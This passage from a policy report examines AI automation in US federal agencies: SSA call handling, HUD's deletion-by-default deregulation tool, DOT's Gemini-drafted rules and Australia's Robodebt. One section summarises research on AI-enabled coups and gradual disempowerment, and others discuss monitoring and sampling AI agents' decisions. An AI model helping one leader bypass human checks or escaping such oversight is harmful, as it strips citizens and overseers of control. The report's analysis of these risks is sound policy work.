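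SSA managers told the auditors they had found no major problems in the field offices, and the agency reported that average waits there fell from 30 to 22 minutes over fiscal 2025. The auditors did not examine the field offices.

### How much work automation took over

The phone data give a rough upper estimate of the labour that automation saved. In fiscal 2025, about 4,500 employees answered 33 million calls, or some 7,300 each. At that rate, answering the 35 million automated calls would have taken about 4,800 more people. The true saving must be smaller, because automation takes the simpler calls. Until April 2025, SSA also counted every automated response as a separate call, so some calls were counted more than once. The upper estimate of 4,800 is about 7 percent of Jancso's 70,000.

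Official figures conflict on whether employees answered fewer calls. The inspector general's figures imply that employees served about 4 million fewer callers in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2024, because the total number served rose by about 27 million while automated calls rose by about 31 million. But according to SSA's budget overview, employees served 4.9 million more. The change of phone system may explain the conflict. For now, it is unclear whether automation reduced employees' workload or only handled additional calls.

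SSA reported that productivity rose by 10 percent in fiscal 2025 and 8 percent in fiscal 2026, but did not say how much of either gain came from AI. It also claimed to have saved 100,000 work years in fiscal 2025, but the public saved that time, not SSA employees.

No agency appears to have published how many full-time equivalents AI has replaced. To measure this, SSA would have to compare the staff hours spent on the same kind of case before and after automation, including time spent correcting errors. For the phone line, it would also have to find out how many of the callers "handled" by the automated system then called again, went to a field office or gave up.

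## Should government work be automated? Arguments and past cases

Some of the strongest advocates of automating government work also criticize DOGE. They agree with its leaders that agencies are slow and their software is old, but they would have tried to fix these problems very differently.

### The case for automation

Jennifer Pahlka helped found the US Digital Service, the unit that Trump turned into DOGE. She told Big Think that she has since become a "huge proponent" of AI in government. Her main example is unemployment insurance, where every state built up a backlog of claims during the pandemic. When New Jersey's legislators demanded an explanation, the state's labour commissioner brought them boxes holding 7,119 pages of active regulations, Pahlka said in KFF Health News' *She Co-Founded the Office That Became DOGE. Now, She Sees ‘Irresponsible Transformation.’* In a crisis, claims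 may rise to 10 or 20 times their usual number, and new staff cannot learn that many rules in time. Pahlka doubts that anyone could cut the rules to a workable length without language models.

Standardised tasks are an easier target for automation. A program applies the same rule to everybody, whereas two clerks may read the same form differently. Even tools that only assist staff can save time. Gray Barrett, a State Department official, estimated that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week on average (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). If that is right, 20 users together save about as many hours as one full-time employee works, but the savings are spread too thinly to eliminate anyone's job.

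Advocates also argue that old systems become riskier the longer agencies keep them. Nikki Collier, the Justice Department's chief information officer, took this view on 17 November 2026, a week after outages hit government and private systems. In *DOJ’s top IT official wants to ‘tear down’ legacy systems*, Wilkinson (2026) quotes Collier as saying that agencies spend countless hours patching legacy systems "when we should be planning to just tear it down". Collier did not propose having AI rewrite the code and had no new money for the work. Collier also expected setbacks and did not know what had caused the outages.

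Waiting also has an advantage, because AI models keep getting better at translating code. But each specialist who retires makes it harder to find out why a rule is in the code. An agency in SSA's position therefore has good reason to record its specialists' knowledge now, even if it rewrites the code later.

Pahlka agreed with DOGE that the government relies too heavily on contractors for its technology. But she disagreed with cutting staff first, telling Big Think that DOGE "cut the workforce without cutting the work". She preferred the approach of Denver's mayor, Mike Johnston, who responded to a budget shortfall by looking for jobs the city could automate and vacancies existing staff could fill. Federal cuts rarely followed such a plan. FAS, a science policy group, found that agencies had lost 20 to 30 percent of some permitting roles in 2025 and 2026, and that new technology was not the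 reason.

### Reasons that a court can review

The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires a federal agency that issues or repeals a regulation to publish its proposal, consider the public's comments and explain its final decision. A court can strike down the decision if the agency overlooked an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The first objection to automation is that an agency cannot properly explain a decision that a model made for it.

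DOGE built a tool for repealing regulations in 2025. A presentation dated 1 July described a review of about 200,000 federal regulations, of which the agencies could eliminate about 100,000, according to Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was an early user. Slides and instructions for its staff, HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), set out the process:

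1. The tool compares each section of a regulation with the relevant statute and marks whether the statute requires it.
2. Staff go through the results in a spreadsheet and agree or disagree.
3. The tool drafts the proposal to repeal the sections marked for deletion.
4. After the public has commented, the tool sorts the comments into groups of similar arguments. Staff choose the ones to use, and the tool drafts the final rule.

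According to the slides, agency staff make all the decisions. But the instructions make deletion the "default case". A reviewer who agrees that a section can go doesn't have to explain why, while one who wants to keep it should write three or four sentences. A reviewer who wants to delete a section the tool would have kept needs to write only one sentence. Staff with hundreds of sections to review have a clear incentive to agree to deletions.

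Some of the tool's criteria also require more than legal research. One covers regulations whose costs to private parties appear to outweigh the public benefits. Reading the statute is not enough to decide this, because it requires evidence about costs and benefits and a judgement about how to weigh them.

The main attraction was speed. According to the slides, the legal work on each section would take 1.2 hours instead of 30. That would save 96 percent of the time, but the same slide gives the saving as 93 percent, so the estimate was probably rough. HUD used the tool on 1,083 sections in under two weeks, and an employee said it had made several errors, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*.

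The Department of Transportation later planned to have Google's Gemini do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. Its general counsel said the rules did not need to be perfect, or even very good, only "good enough". In *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, Ascher (2026) argued that this view is mistaken because courts read an agency's reasoning closely. Ascher also argued that officials who merely proofread a model's draft may be breaking the law, because the agency itself has to weigh the evidence and answer public comments, but acknowledged that no court had tested this argument.

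A counterargument is that courts judge the reasons an agency publishes, whoever drafted them. If a lawyer checks a model's draft against the evidence and corrects it, the result may be as sound as one written by hand. Bridget Dooling, a law professor, accepts that AI has legitimate uses in rulemaking, but argues that litigants can't challenge a regulation over an agency's misuse of AI unless they know the agency used it. Agencies do not disclose AI use for individual regulations, and AI-written text can pass unnoticed, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026).

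Requests for records have been slow to produce information about how agencies use AI. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, asked four agencies for documents on their use of AI in summer 2025, and later sued. In their answer in *Democracy Forward Foundation v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2026), the agencies denied breaking the law but admitted that they had not decided on any of the requests when the group sued.

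Disclosure would help with Dooling's problem, but it would do less to stop agencies from using AI to write better justifications for the same decisions. The economist James Broughel (2026) warned that this may happen if agencies' incentives stay the same, in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, his reply to Nick Caputo, a governance scholar who is more hopeful about AI in the bureaucracy. HUD's instructions give this worry some support because they start from the conclusion that a section should be removed. Pahlka also wants AI to help shorten the rules, but she would first ask what a programme is meant to achieve, and she expects elected politicians to decide what to cut.

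### One faulty rule and many victims

A program that applies a rule incorrectly repeats the mistake in every similar case, while a clerk who misunderstands the rule makes mistakes only in the cases that clerk handles. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known example of an automated error like this in a benefits system.

The scheme began as a pilot in early 2015, according to Services Australia, the agency that now pays the country's benefits. It was supposed to recover overpayments by comparing the income people had reported while on benefits with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave a yearly total, which the scheme divided evenly across the year.

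Take someone who earned A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work and then spent the other 13 on benefits with no income:

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

This person correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging makes it look as if they hid A$1,000 a fortnight, A$13,000 in all, and owe back some or all of their benefits. It gives the right answer only for people whose income is steady all year. The policy scholar Peter Whiteford pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially likely to be affected by this error because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

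Whiteford had warned about the method in 2017, when the scheme was already under heavy public criticism. A tribunal also ruled against averaging in many individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the government kept using averaging for everyone else. It stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income in November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based even partly on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The federal judge who approved the settlement in 2021 put the unlawful claims at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people.

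The Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It found that averaging alone could never prove a debt. In a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, it called it "an extraordinary assumption" that anyone with such a debt must have failed to report income. The government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle.

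Defenders of automation can answer that a central rule is also easier to correct. Once the Australian government stopped averaging incomes, it could identify the affected debts and cancel them together, whereas thousands of separate mistakes by clerks would be much harder to find. But by then the government had been issuing false debts for more than four years.

Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than modern AI, so it is more useful as a lesson in oversight than as evidence of how accurate today's models would be. The program did what officials had designed it to do, and they kept it running after outsiders had explained the error. A pilot did not prevent this. Someone needed to check a sample of the debts against people's actual payslips and have the authority to stop the scheme.

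### Civil servants who can refuse

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders objected to automation in a February 2025 essay, posted on Schneier's site as *AI and Civil Service Purges*. They argued that civil servants slow down abrupt change because there are many of them and they have long careers. A president who wants to redirect the government needs officials to carry out the orders, and so has to persuade or replace thousands of people. If AI agents did the work, changing their instructions might be enough. An immigration agency could start pursuing a different group of people overnight, or a regulator could stop looking at a favoured company.

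Two research papers from 2025 apply similar reasoning to the state. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, and that AI systems loyal to one leader could remove this dependence. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower process that could happen without anyone planning it. It argues that governments respond to citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes and labour, and that this incentive weakens as AI replaces the labour. Both papers are mostly about systems more capable and more widely deployed than the federal government's current bots.

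The same resistance can also frustrate a government carrying out the lawful policies it was elected on. Schneier and Sanders accept this and grant that AI could in theory help new leaders do what voters wanted, but they worry that it would help an authoritarian equally well.

Human refusal is also less dependable than the argument implies. In February 2025, 21 employees of the renamed Digital Service resigned rather than assist DOGE, and Michael Lewis has since written a book about civil servants who resisted it, which PBS News covered in *In 'Blockers,' Michael Lewis highlights government workers who resisted DOGE* (2026). But staff at SSA went along with DOGE's demand for extra fraud checks on claims made by phone. The checks found two probable frauds in 110,000 calls and slowed retirement claims by 25 percent. A former senior official said employees had known there was no fraud but feared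 for their jobs, according to public policy scholar Don Moynihan's *What DOGE gets wrong about tech and government*.

Civil servants are a much better check when the law protects them from dismissal. An automated agency would need some substitute, such as requiring several officials to approve any change to an agent's instructions and giving courts and inspectors general a record of every change. Developers could also train the agents to refuse unlawful orders, but that would achieve little if the person giving the orders could switch to another model.

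### Who would check the AI?

Many proposals for AI in government rely on a human in the loop, a person who must check or approve what the system does. Will reported that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said on 21 October 2026 that this was "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff or contractors to do these checks. Rojas wanted AI tools to do the work and report back.

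Rojas would give each agent as little access and as narrow a role as possible, and would monitor the tools and networks continuously. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, spoke in favour of keeping humans in the loop and said that AI already poses a real threat to security.

Rojas's safeguards suit his field, security. They can stop an agent from opening files it shouldn't read. They would not detect that an agent deciding benefit claims had refused someone who qualified, so someone has to review its decisions.

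The Department of Transportation had 4,000 fewer employees when it was planning its AI-written regulations, and those it had lost included more than 100 attorneys, according to Auto Connected Car's *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026). Gemini may save time on drafts, but the department has fewer lawyers to find the mistakes in them.

In *Jen Pahlka*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview, Pahlka argued that safeguards which look reasonable on paper can become impassable barriers in an overworked, cautious bureaucracy. A rule that a person must approve every AI output could have this effect, or it could become a formality, with staff clicking "approve" hundreds of times a day.

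Agencies could instead check a random sample. If 2 percent of an agent's decisions were wrong, a careful review of 1,000 of them would find about 20 mistakes, enough to reveal the problem at a small fraction of the cost of checking everything. But a sample that size would usually miss rare errors. A fault that affected one case in 10,000 would have about a 90 percent chance of not appearing in the sample, yet it would harm 7,000 people among 70 million beneficiaries. Sampling therefore has to come with a good appeals process, and both need experienced staff.

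Cutting jobs in the name of AI may also have made AI harder to introduce. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argues that DOGE's emphasis on efficiency and smaller staffs did little to win employees over. It recommends presenting AI as a way to improve services. This seems sensible, since few people will help automate a task if they expect to lose their job as a result.

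### DOGE and the technologists it displaced

The federal government already had teams of technologists when DOGE arrived. The US Digital Service and 18F, a technology consultancy inside the government, both started in 2014, after the failed launch of the health insurance website Healthcare.gov. They were part of the civic tech movement, whose members mostly came from outside government and wanted to make public services easier to use. The Trump administration closed 18F in 2025.

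Moynihan (2026), in *DOGE vs. Civic Tech*, compares DOGE with the civic tech movement, drawing on interviews with civic tech leaders before and after DOGE took power. Both groups thought that government technology needed fixing and that the rules got in the way, but civic technologists mostly looked for ways to work within the rules, while DOGE often ignored them. Civic technologists thought government was worth improving and built services such as Direct File, a free way to file taxes online. DOGE's leaders saw mainly waste and fraud in government, so they cut staff, looked for work to automate and ended Direct File.

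In Moynihan's account, the civic tech movement had made some of DOGE's mistakes a decade earlier. Its early members expected good engineers and open data to be enough, but learned that they also had to understand policy and win over the staff. Sahil Lavingia, who built the contract review tool at Veterans Affairs, came to a similar view within weeks. He told an interviewer that "the government works" and that he had hoped for more easy wins. DOGE dismissed him soon after the interview appeared.

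Moynihan had predicted that DOGE would be a disaster, and his interviews include civic tech's account of itself but not DOGE's. Tyler Hassen, a former oil executive who led DOGE's work at the Interior Department, defends DOGE in a memoir, *Inside DOGE*. *He spent 11 months inside DOGE* (Dwoskin, 2026) reports that Hassen rejected the idea that its members had acted without thinking, and said he used to wake at three in the morning wondering whether he was doing the right thing. His defence addresses the charge that DOGE was careless more than the charge that it failed. On results, Moynihan cites the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress and found that DOGE had not substantiated the savings it claimed.

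Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, made a more persuasive case for part of DOGE's approach. He thought DOGE's failure was predictable, but took no comfort in a government so dysfunctional that even Musk could not change it. He blamed this dysfunction on hiring and procurement rules and on the habits of career staff, who in his experience often left obstacles they could have removed. In his view, the government still needs outsiders who do not know what is supposed to be impossible.
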